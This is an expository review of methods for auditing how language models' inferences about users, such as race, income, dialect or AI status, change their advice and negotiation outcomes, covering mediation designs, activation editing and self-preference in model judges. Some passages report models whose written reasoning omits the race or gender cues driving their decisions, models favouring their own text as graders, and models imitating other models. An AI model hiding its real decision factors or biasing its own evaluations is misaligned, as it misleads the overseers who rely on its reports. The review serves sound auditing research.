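OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet its advice changed the most. When the same request came in dialect rather than standard English, it answered yes about 4% more often in one yes-or-no task and 8% more often in the other, and it recommended salaries 8% lower. Tonneau and his co-authors attribute these changes to the wording itself.

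If they are right, the reading grade of the wording probably isn't the feature that matters. African American English lowered the grade by 0.65, which by OLMo 2's coefficients should have produced slightly fewer yes answers in both tasks, not more. For salaries, the lower grade predicts a drop of about $260, whereas 8% of an $80,000 salary is $6,400. Grammar or vocabulary could still matter in ways that the reading grade doesn't capture.

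The measurement may also have failed. OLMo 2 didn't answer "Black" for names or earlier conversations either, so its answers can't show whether it perceives no race or perceives race but nearly always answers "white". If dialect raised the probability of the answer "Black" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, the answers would look the same. OLMo 2's weights are public, so an auditor could measure this probability directly or examine the model's internal activity. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) identified neurons in several models that respond strongly to cues for race and ethnicity. If similar neurons in OLMo 2 responded to dialect, the zero in the table would probably be a measurement failure.

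OLMo 2 might also have inferred something other than race, which was all that Tonneau and his co-authors asked about. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) compared models' housing-related judgments of people who write standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English or Nigerian Pidgin, and found bias along two dimensions, racial identity and prestige. If OLMo 2 took the writer to be poorly educated, it could recommend a lower salary without considering race.

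Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* against treating dialect bias as a reaction to dialect features alone. People often judge Black speakers' language through assumptions about professionalism, status and competence, and models may reproduce those judgments. This is a reason to suspect that OLMo 2 inferred something about the person, but it doesn't show what the model inferred.

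A model may also use different internal mechanisms to classify people and to make biased judgments about them. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed features of Gemma 2 9B that contributed to race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic groups that names suggest. A model can therefore recognise a group without showing the bias. The experiment didn't test whether a model can show bias without recognition, as OLMo 2 would have to.

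### Internal differences that hardly reach the output

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, report the opposite of the pattern in OLMo 2. They gave three open models 2,000 work-related questions, each followed by a short self-description such as "I'm a woman". To measure how competent each model took the user to be, they found the direction in its activations that separates self-described experts from novices, and calculated how far each prompt's activations pointed that way. They compared this score with the reading level of the answers.

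The scores differed between racial groups, but the reading level hardly changed. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gave higher scores to Black and white users than to Hispanic and Asian users. Stated income affected both measures. The result for race is uncertain because a caption in the paper reports no significant differences between racial or gender groups. Reading level is a narrow measure of treatment because two answers at the same level can give very different advice.

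### Topic as a rival explanation

The models tested by Tonneau and his co-authors almost never classified a user as Black based on earlier conversations, but such conversations can still change a model's advice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) investigated which features of a conversation have this effect. They took more than 34,000 conversations with people who had stated their own demographic details, added 250 questions about salaries, health, law, politics and benefits, and collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

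Differences between demographic groups were small. Where they were significant, the groups furthest apart differed by $342 in recommended salary on average, whereas two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The researchers predicted the advice from the users' demographics and from the topic, emotion, politeness, readability and other features of the conversations. Topic was generally the best predictor. For example, conversations about luxury travel were associated with higher recommended salaries, and conversations about job searches with lower ones.

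They also compared pairs of users directly. The table shows the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users.

| | Same demographic group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,677 | $1,681 |

A change of topic added $173 to $194 to the difference, and a change of group added $4 to $25. Topic can still produce a disparity between groups. Younger users, for example, discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic features by a median of 15%.

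Neplenbroek and her co-authors think it unlikely that inferences about users' demographics are the main cause, partly because models guessed users' groups poorly. Kimi K2.6 scored 68.4 for ethnicity, compared with 73.2 for always guessing the largest group. Probes on Gemma and Llama did slightly better than guessing in most cases. But Kimi K2.6 wasn't one of the models giving advice, and all these scores measure whether a guess matches the user's true group. A model that wrongly takes a user to be rich may still recommend a higher salary as a result. Someone who asks about luxury travel may well seem rich, so topic could be a cue for perceived income rather than an alternative explanation.

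In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model learns a person's demographics. Three models repeatedly chose 10 posts to recommend from pools of 100, written by people whose race and other attributes were known from a survey. When the models saw only the text, all three under-recommended posts by Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. With controls for topic, length, tone and other features of the posts, this difference remained significant only for Anthropic's model.

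Adding each post author's demographics, including race, changed the recommendations little. Perceived race could still have caused the original gap, because the models could already have inferred race from the posts, or stating it could have prompted them to avoid bias.

### Comparing a neutral answer with gendered ones

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's inferences about a writer affect its answers. They collected 212 questions that contain no information about who is asking, such as how to apply for a business loan, and asked 18 models to infer the writer's gender, race, income, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always made a guess, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The most common guesses were male, white, well-off, urban and highly educated.

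These defaults are partly due to the prompt, which listed two options for each attribute and no "unknown". When the researchers added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, most of the guesses about gender and race disappeared.

For three of the models, Panda and colleagues then collected answers to the same questions with no gender given, with a male user and with a female user. If a model had assumed that the user was a man, its answer with no gender given should resemble the answer for a man more than the one for a woman. They measured the resemblance with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers, and used those numbers to calculate how close two answers were in meaning.

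| Model and inferred gender | Questions | Answer for the inferred gender | Answer for the other gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, male | 157 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, female | 53 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, male | 57 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, female | 82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, male | 105 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, female | 64 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The paper's table labels these numbers as distances, but its text describes them as similarities. If they are distances, the neutral answers were slightly closer to the answers for the inferred gender, and if they are similarities, the result reverses. All six differences are significant. Values above 0.9 would be normal for similarities but surprisingly large for distances between two answers to the same question. Until someone recalculates the figures, they are weak evidence for either conclusion.

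Even if they are distances, the topic of the question could explain the pattern. The models tended to infer that the writer was a woman when the question was about care and a man when it was about technology. A neutral answer to a question about care may emphasise empathy because of the subject, and the answer for a woman may do so because of a stereotype. The two answers would then be similar even if the model had assumed nothing about the writer's gender. An auditor could check this by comparing questions on the same topic from which the model inferred different genders.

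## Changing the perceived attribute instead of measuring it

When a model forms its own impression of a user, whatever shaped the impression may also have shaped the answer. An auditor can avoid this problem by randomizing the selling agent's perception of the buyer, as the auditor already does with the buyer's name. If the auditor decides which buyers the agent perceives as low-income, a buyer's question about instalments can no longer explain both the perception and the discount.

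The auditor can state the attribute in the prompt, which works on any model, or edit the activations, which requires the weights. A statement may affect the discount for reasons unrelated to what the agent would have inferred, and an edit may remove more or less than the auditor intended.

### Stating the buyer's income

In a crossed design, every name appears with every version of a statement. The auditor runs each A name and each B name with the buyer's income unstated, stated as high and stated as low. In the earlier discount example, where a B name costs the buyer $4 and perceived low income costs $20, the averages would be:

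| Buyer's name | Income unstated | Stated as high | Stated as low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $96 | $100 | $80 |
| B | $82 | $96 | $76 |
| Disparity | $14 | $4 | $4 |

The disparity shrinks from $14 to $4 when the agent no longer has to infer the buyer's income. This is consistent with inferred income causing most of the original disparity.

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, proposed this kind of design for surveys, where researchers give only some respondents information about a possible mediator. The design identifies the total effect, here $14, and the controlled direct effect, here $4. Because the auditor randomises both the name and the statement, neither estimate relies on sequential ignorability. But Acharya and colleagues note that the design can't identify the indirect effect separately. The $10 reduction combines the indirect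 effect with any interaction, meaning any difference between the two kinds of name in how much perceived income matters.

The earlier variant in which perceived low income costs B-name buyers $20 but A-name buyers $10 has such an interaction. The disparity is $16 when income is unstated, $4 when it is stated as high and $14 when it is stated as low. Stating a high income therefore reduces the disparity by $12 and stating a low income reduces it by $2, while the indirect effect is $5 or $10, depending on the order of the steps.

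An auditor who stated only high incomes could even conclude that names affect discounts through inferred income when they don't. Suppose the agent perceives half of all buyers as low-income, whatever their names, and reduces a B-name buyer's discount by $10 only if it perceives the buyer as low-income. The disparity is $5 when income is unstated, zero when a high income is stated and $10 when a low income is stated. Stating a high income eliminates the disparity, although the names never changed perceived income.

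Stating both levels helps catch this. If the names don't change perceived income, the disparity with income unstated should be roughly an average of the other two, so it should fall between them. A disparity larger than both, like the $14 and $16 above, suggests a real indirect effect, if the agent treats a stated income the same way as an inferred one.

The disparity can also shrink just because the prompt contains more information. Stating an item's value reduced the disparity in the audit by Salinas and colleagues, although the value revealed nothing about the seller. The auditor should therefore add a condition with an irrelevant statement of the same length, such as the buyer's preferred delivery day.

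The agent also has to believe the statement. Crabtree and colleagues found that people still ranked Black names lower in class than white names when both were paired with the same degree. If the agent expects Lakisha to earn less than Emily even when the prompt says that both have high incomes, some of the remaining $4 may still come from a difference in perceived income. The auditor can check by asking the agent for an exact income in a separate copy of each version.

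### When a stated identity has effects of its own

Telling a model a person's race can have a different effect from letting the model infer it. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, only the dialect of the instruction hinted at the user's identity. Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the sentence.

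| Identity | Stated | Hinted by dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Singaporean | 18.8% | 0.8% |

Stating that the user was Black instead of white raised Gemma's failure rate by 8.2 percentage points, while writing the instruction in African American English instead of standard English raised it by 0.9 points. An auditor who stated users' race to learn how Gemma treats people whose race it infers from dialect could overestimate the effect about ninefold. The effect of dialect might also be small because Gemma didn't connect the dialect with race.

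Haq and Saldías attribute the higher rates to safety training that makes models react to explicit labels. But only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In most of the others, the model asked for clarification or for the rest of the prompt, which is also a natural response to an unfinished sentence. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because users who stated their identity also said they were sales executives. This may help explain why stating an identity raised the rate for white users too. The comparison between stated Black and stated white users avoids this problem, since those prompts differ by a single word.

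Stating an identity can also hide a bias. Haq and Saldías cite earlier research in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but negative ones when only dialect implied it. An auditor who tested those models only by stating race would have missed the negative stereotypes.

There is some evidence that stated and hinted identities also differ inside a model. *Tracing the Latent Threads* trained separate probes on clinical notes that named a patient's race and on notes that mentioned only a language or country. The race probes were associated with words such as "African" and "black", and the language and country probes with places such as Haiti. The neurons found with the two kinds of probe overlapped only partly. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the second set of notes mentioned languages and countries.

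An auditor can test whether a statement has an effect of its own by adding it to names that already convey the attribute clearly. If the agent almost always perceives buyers with a certain name as low-income, stating that they are low-income should barely change their discount. If the discount falls a lot, the agent is reacting to something about the statement besides the income it conveys.

### Removing what a cue changed

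Editing activations leaves the prompt unchanged, so there is no added statement for the agent to react to. Yan and colleagues tried this in their study of film recommendations. They had 50 matched dialogues for each of nine kinds of user, such as Asian users or children. For each pair, they subtracted the activations in the neutral dialogue from those in the dialogue with cues:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{cued}} - A_{\text{neutral}}$$

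Across the five models, the correlation between the size of this difference and the change in recommendations was highest for Llama 3 8B with Asian cues ($r = 0.87$). Cues for a white user didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and for those cues the correlation with the change in film plots never exceeded 0.34.

Some dialogues combined two kinds of cue, such as race and age. In the three models tested for this, the combined change in film plots was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the changes from each kind alone. This makes it harder to measure one cue's share by removing it. If each of two cues changes the recommendations by 10 units alone, and both together change them by 14, removing either one reduces the change by only 4.

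To remove a cue's influence, Yan and colleagues averaged $\Delta A$ over many dialogues to get a single direction $v$, scaled to length 1. They then edited the activations $h$ while three of the models chose films:

$$h' = h - \alpha (v \cdot h) v$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes exactly the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. Higher values reverse that part. At $\alpha = 5$, for example, it becomes −4 times its original value, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. Setting $\alpha = 1$ is therefore the better test of what the model does without the cue's influence.

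The table compares these edits with an instruction to ignore the attribute. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the attribute.

| Model | Target (other cue present) | Exact removal | Best strength tried | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Race (age) | −5.9 | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race (gender) | −1.9 | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender (race) | −0.9 | −16.9 | +2.2 |
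| Llama 3 8B | Race (gender) | −1.7 | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gender (race) | +2.7 | +1.4 | −7.6 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that removal often works better than an instruction. On their other measure, how much the film plots changed, removal did at least as well in 16 of 18 comparisons, and up to 9.2 times as well on Qwen3-8B. But the largest advantages came from edits that went well beyond exact removal. On the measure in the table, the instruction worked better on Llama in four of six comparisons, even when the edit was at its best strength.

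The exact edits on Qwen3-8B show that the direction mattered. Equally large changes along a random direction slightly raised the share of race-associated films instead of lowering it.

But $\Delta A$ contains everything the cues changed, and nothing shows that it represents perceived race. A cue such as Kwanzaa could affect a list of films through its topic, even if the model inferred nothing about the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate demographic content from related topics, and they don't claim that the models inferred anyone's identity.

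The same problem would arise in the laptop audit. Subtracting the activations for Emily from those for Lakisha gives a difference that includes race, income, age and how common the name is. If the auditor removed the whole difference, the disparity would disappear whatever had caused it.

### Finding a direction for race

To test perceived race, the auditor can use other material to find a direction for race in the model's activations, then check whether removing it changes the effect of the cue under study. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for hiring in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They found their directions using short, artificial decision scenarios that varied people's race and gender, then applied them to real résumés.

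For race, they took the difference between a model's average activations for white and Black people, adjusted it for how much each activation varied, and scaled the result to length 1. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h - b) u$$

Here $u$ is the direction and $b$ is the midpoint. If the average along $u$ is 2 for Black applicants and 6 for white applicants, every applicant gets a value of 4. They made this change at every layer and token, and did the same for gender.

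The four open models showed little bias in a simple hiring task when instructed not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and culture, using material from Meta's careers page. The gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. Across the models and scenarios, the edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1.

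A second experiment provides more evidence about perceived race. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too, even though its directions came from names. A direction that captured only the spelling or rarity of names would probably not have reduced it.

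This is better evidence for perceived race than a difference taken from the audited cue itself. But names and colleges can suggest class as well as race, so the direction might contain some of each. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't definitively isolate race, and that colleges also signal prestige and region. An auditor could use prompts that state income to find a separate direction for it, then compare the effects of removing each direction.

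### Comparing the edit with the model's report

Suppose the selling agent answers "Black" when asked about Lakisha's race. If removing the race direction eliminates the disparity, the answer and the edit both support the explanation that perceived race contributes to it. If the disparity remains, the agent may be able to name her race without using it. An agent that associates her name directly with low income and sets the discount by income alone would produce this result.

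If that agent instead inferred her income from her race, the edit would also prevent the inference about income, and the disparity would disappear. Editing only the later layers, after the agent has formed a view of her income, might distinguish these explanations. The auditor would first have to find where in the model the agent forms that view.

An edit can also overturn a conclusion that race played no part. If the agent answers "unknown" but the disparity disappears when the auditor removes the race direction, the agent's answer was probably misleading. Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem with written reasoning. They searched the reasoning of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in conditions with significant gaps and found no mention of race or gender, including for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cue changed. They didn't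 edit these closed models, so the reasoning that omitted race and gender came from different models than the successful edits.

A disparity that survives an edit is weak evidence against perceived race as the cause unless the edit blocked the information about race. Yan and colleagues note that they didn't test whether a probe could still recover the attribute after their edit. Asking the edited agent for Lakisha's race isn't enough to show that the information was blocked. *Tracing the Latent Threads* found that changing neurons linked to explicit racial terms altered the models' answers about patients' race more than changing neurons linked to places and languages. The paper attributes this to the first group being more directly involved in producing racial labels. An edit could therefore change the race the agent reports for Lakisha without changing the information it uses to set the discount.

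A better check is to give a copy of the agent an explicit rule, such as offering Black buyers a discount five points smaller, and run that copy with and without the edit. If the rule still produces a gap between Lakisha and Emily after the edit, the agent still has information about race. The auditor then can't conclude much from a disparity that remains in the real audit.

### Swapping values instead of removing them

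The auditor can estimate the controlled direct effect by moving every buyer to the same midpoint, and the indirect effect by instead copying a value from the matching run under the other name.

In the discount example, the auditor would run the negotiation with an A name but set the activations for perceived income to their values under a B name. If the average discount falls from $96 to $86, the indirect effect is $10. The swap produces a combination of name and perceived income that mediation analysis can only infer.

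Yan and colleagues used a cruder swap to choose which layers to edit. They copied all of one layer's activations at the last token from a dialogue with cues into the matching neutral dialogue, then measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved toward those in the dialogue with cues. A swap for perceived income would have to copy only the part that represents income. This would no longer require sequential ignorability, but it would require a direction that captures all of the agent's view of income and nothing else that affects the discount.

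### Damage to related information

An edit can remove information that the agent needs for other purposes. Karvonen and Marks tested their models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The edit lowered the scores of Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B by less than half a point, but it lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by 3.7 points. When they set the directions to zero instead of the midpoint, the Gemma 3 models could no longer give valid answers.

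Directions for different attributes can also overlap. When Yan and colleagues removed the race direction from Qwen3-8B at the strength that worked best, the share of race-associated films fell by 13.0 points, but the share of age-associated films also fell by 10.4. In an audit, removing the race direction could remove some of what the agent inferred about income or age, and the auditor might attribute the effects of those inferences to race.

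An edit can also produce a false positive by damaging the agent more generally. If it damages the agent so much that it offers everyone 5%, the disparity disappears for a reason unrelated to race. The auditor should therefore check that the edited agent still gives larger discounts for laptops in worse condition and still responds to the buyer's opening offer. The auditor can also try an equally large edit along a random direction. If that eliminates the disparity too, the results show that the agent is fragile, but not why it offered Lakisha a smaller discount.

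## Whether the counterpart is human, another model or a copy

The buyer in the laptop audit could be an AI agent that shops on someone's behalf. If such buyers get smaller discounts than human ones, the auditor again has to find out what the selling agent perceived and whether that perception lowered the discount. AI status is harder to study than race in one respect, because Lakisha's race is invented, but if a second model writes her messages, they contain real evidence that she is an AI.

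"AI status" covers three perceptions. The agent may perceive the buyer as a human or an AI, as a particular model such as Claude or GPT, or as the same model as itself. The auditor needs a separate question for each, because the agent may be sure that an AI wrote the messages but unable to tell which one, and because each perception could change the discount for a different reason. The agent might offer an AI less because it doesn't expect an AI to resent a low offer, offer a weak model less because it expects that model to accept, and split the difference with a copy of itself because it expects the copy to reason as it does.

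### A label is only a cue

Suppose the auditor tells the selling agent that the buyer is human in some runs and an AI in others, while the same second model plays the buyer in every run. The agent may not believe the "human" label if the buyer's messages read like a model's. Even without a label, it may infer from the writing that the buyer is an AI.

Current models are good at telling AI-written from human-written text when the texts are long. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one document at a time, without tools or reference texts. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written ones. But the documents averaged about 750 words, and a buyer's message might have only twenty.

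*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) had four commercial models judge whether short German chat messages were written by a human or an AI. Students wrote the human messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI messages with instructions to sound natural, and some versions also took account of students' comments on what still sounded artificial. Under every prompt wording, each model labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

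The models' confidence ratings could be more informative than their answers. Laubrock calculated how often a model rated a randomly chosen AI message as more likely to be AI than a randomly chosen human one, which happens half the time if the model is guessing. Opus 4.6 did this 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, so it could evidently tell many of the messages apart, although it nearly always answered "human". The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, did it 20% to 34% of the time, so it tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI.

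Laubrock also trained probes on six open models, before and after their training as assistants. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. Simple classifiers based on words and short phrases separated the texts too, so the probes may have picked up differences in wording that the models never used to judge who wrote a text.

### Which features of a text suggest an AI

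In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test with both people and models as judges. Each judge read a short story about a social situation, such as a misunderstanding, and two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half the judges had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. The table shows their sensitivity, $d'$, which is zero for guessing, about 2 for an unbiased judge who is right 84% of the time, and negative for a judge who is usually wrong.

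| Judge | Author of the AI answers | Asked to pick the AI | Asked to pick the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was looking for the AI or the human. Its own answers were usually longer, so it did well at finding the AI and badly at finding the human. An auditor who asked the selling agent only "Is this buyer an AI?" could miss this kind of error, and should also ask "Is this buyer a human?" in another copy.

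To find out which features GPT-5 relied on, Zhao and her co-authors predicted its choices from twelve features of the texts. GPT-5 associated dense punctuation and redundancy with AI, and typos with people. These features distinguished AI answers from human ones, whereas human judges still relied heavily on length, which no longer distinguished them.

GPT-5's explanations were less reliable than its choices. The explanations cited an analytical tone, detail and readability as signs of an AI, but GPT-5 was more likely to label answers with these features as human. An auditor who wants to know why the selling agent takes a buyer for an AI would therefore learn more by editing the buyer's messages than by asking the agent. Adding typos to a model's messages would test one of the features, though typos may also make the buyer seem rushed or less educated.

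The judges knew that exactly one of the two answers came from an AI. A selling agent is not told anything similar, and it may never consider whether the buyer is an AI unless something in the negotiation raises the question.

### Recording the belief with and without the label

The auditor can find out how far the agent believes a label by varying both the label and the author of the buyer's messages. In a separate copy of each negotiation, the auditor asks for the probability that the buyer is an AI. In this invented example, the agent starts with a discount of $100 and subtracts $20 times that probability:

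| Buyer's messages | Label | Agent's probability that the buyer is an AI | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | None | 90% | $82 |
| Written by a model | "Human" | 50% | $90 |
| Written by a model | "AI" | 99% | $80 |
| Written by a person | None | 10% | $98 |
| Written by a person | "Human" | 1% | $100 |
| Written by a person | "AI" | 50% | $90 |

An auditor who used only model-written messages would find a $10 gap between the labels. A buyer loses $20 when the agent goes from certain that the buyer is human to certain that it is an AI, but the gap is half that because the "human" label left the agent undecided. Dividing the gap by the change in belief, 49 percentage points, recovers the $20, as long as the label affects the discount only through this belief.

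The probabilities follow Bayes' rule. If $p_0$ is the agent's probability without a label and $p_1$ its probability with the "AI" label, then

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \log k$$

Here $k$ is the agent's estimate of how many times more likely an AI is than a human to carry this label. In the example, $k$ is 9, and the "human" label subtracts $\log 9$ instead. If the agent considers a label uninformative, $k$ is 1 and the label changes nothing.

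Real models may not weigh such information correctly. When Laubrock told models what share of the texts came from an AI, the log-odds of the base models moved too little, and those of most assistant versions moved too much. The auditor therefore has to measure the belief under each label instead of calculating it from the belief without a label.

The agent can remember a label without believing it. It can correctly answer "human" when asked what the prompt said about the buyer, and still put the probability that the buyer is an AI at 90%. The auditor should ask both what the prompt said and what the agent believes. It also helps to test the agent's confidence ratings on messages whose author is known, since GPT-5.4-mini's ratings would have misled an auditor.

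### Which model the counterpart is

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify the family of another model, such as GPT or Llama, from a single response. The responses included maths solutions, code, summaries and answers to political questions. The identifying model chose among five families or answered "Cannot Identify". Many models identified their own family more than 90% of the time. They did worse with other families, although they recognised GPT moderately well.

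A model that always names its own family will also score 100% on its own family. Choi and her co-authors therefore mainly report the F1 score, which penalises false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$R$ is the share of a family's texts that the model correctly identifies, and $P$ is the share of the texts it attributes to that family that do come from it. The GPT models had an $F_1$ of 0.37 for their own family on maths. Two of the nine models in the test were GPT models, so if all nine contributed equally, a model that always answered "GPT" would have an $R$ of 1, a $P$ of 2/9 and an $F_1$ of 0.36. In a follow-up test, the GPT models scored 0.34 for their own family and at most 0.02 for any other. Their apparent self-recognition may therefore be mostly a habit of answering "GPT". The Claude models scored 0.42 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT, which no single default answer could produce.

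Models were often inaccurate at identifying models from other families. On code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified GPT-4o-mini's family 41% of the time, Mistral's 26% and Llama 3.1's 3%. It recognized its own family in Claude 3.5 Haiku's code only 42% of the time, and never named that exact version. Exposure in training probably matters, since models identified 33.8% of responses from models released before their own training data ended and 14.9% of those from newer ones.

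These models are out of date, and newer ones are much better at recognizing text from the largest labs' models. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right lab for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but no model they tested got more than 35% right for the other eight labs. Models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT. If a selling agent treats Claude differently, a buyer that uses Kimi K3 may get the same treatment. A counterpart can also imitate another model on purpose. In sample conversations in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek imitated Grok while another model questioned them.

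Choi and her co-authors also tested how a model's behaviour changes when the prompt reveals who its counterpart is. In one experiment, a model explained a maths problem to a second model, the solver, which saw only the explanation. Telling the first model the solver's name raised the accuracy of weaker solvers, such as Mistral 7B, by up to 10%, and made almost no difference for stronger ones. OpenAI's o4-mini gave Mistral more detailed explanations than it gave GPT-4o-mini. In another experiment, models answered questions with or without being told which model would judge the answers. Most judges preferred the answers written specifically for them, but DeepSeek did not when it was both writer and judge.

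Revealing a model's name changes behaviour, but the name also indicates how capable the model is, and the explainer may have responded only to that. An auditor could test this by describing the solver as "a small model that makes algebra mistakes" without naming it, or by giving the wrong name. The experiments also don't show what a model does when it has to infer its counterpart's name.

### Self-recognition and self-preference

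Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above other text of equal quality. This matters to developers because they often use models to grade other models' answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it as their own. In mediation analysis, the text's source is the cue, recognition is the mediator and the rating is the decision.

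All three models tested could tell their own text from other text more often than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned models to recognise their own text better or worse, and found that self-preference rose and fell roughly in line with recognition. This is better evidence than a correlation across ordinary models, because the researchers changed the mediator, recognition, directly. But fine-tuning can also change a model's preferences in other ways, so they also fine-tuned models on other properties that might have explained the result.

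Their explanation has three premises: the model overrates its own text, it recognises the text as its own while rating it, and this recognition raises the rating. Later studies dispute different premises.

A model that gives its own answer the highest rating may not be biased, because that answer may be the best one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold" rating, which represents the answer's actual quality, from the model's rating of its own answer. The earlier work surveyed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) gives some support to the objection that there is no bias to explain. In one study, most of the self-preference that strong models showed on tasks with checkable answers was justified. In another, which compared texts of equal quality, eight of 20 models favoured their own text and nine favoured the other text.

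Quality doesn't fully explain why models favour their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a model ranked its own medical answer with how other models ranked the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

Another objection is that models give higher ratings to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the words of a text, as it usually does for its own. If so, the bias is real but recognition doesn't cause it. Familiarity could both raise the rating and make the model more likely to call the text its own, just as a question about instalments could affect both perceived income and the discount.

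*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing texts with similar perplexity. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, its measure of self-preference, which is 1 when there is none, was 1.48 for coding tasks and 1.03 for health questions. So familiarity is a poor explanation for the coding result, while little self-preference remained to be explained for health questions. On coding tasks, self-preference was also stronger for texts that the model identified as its own. This fits the recognition account, but a model might also identify a text as its own because it thinks the text is good.

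*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found no detectable preference for a model's own writing beyond a taste for AI-written text that models share. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, models favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own answers. A preference that is equally strong for related models' answers doesn't require a model to recognise its own.

In the medical study, hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and the paper concludes that models have an affinity for their own output rather than recognising it. Hiding the names isn't enough to show this, because a model may recognise its own style without a name, just as the selling agent may realise that a "human" label is false.

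False labels provide the clearest evidence that perceived authorship can change a rating. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models rated their own work 5.16 on average when it was correctly labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as another author's. The text was identical, so neither quality nor familiarity can explain the difference. But without labels, self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for quality and for how strict each model was. It therefore remains doubtful that models' recognition of their own text explains much of their self-preference in ordinary use.

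The same uncertainty arises if the selling agent gives a copy of itself a 9% discount and other models 6%. The agent may recognise the copy, or it may find the copy's messages persuasive. The auditor can keep the copy's messages fixed and change only the label, from "a copy of you" to "another model". The auditor can also remove the label and have a third model paraphrase the messages. If paraphrasing eliminates the gap but the agent never thought it was dealing with a copy, recognition is an unlikely explanation.

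### Separating the label from conduct in bargaining

Humans and AI agents bargain differently, so if they get different deals, the cause may be how they behave rather than how others perceive them. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, avoided this problem by having people play every role. Groups of three divided 12 points in each of ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split. Each of the 2,234 participants saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but didn't know their own label.

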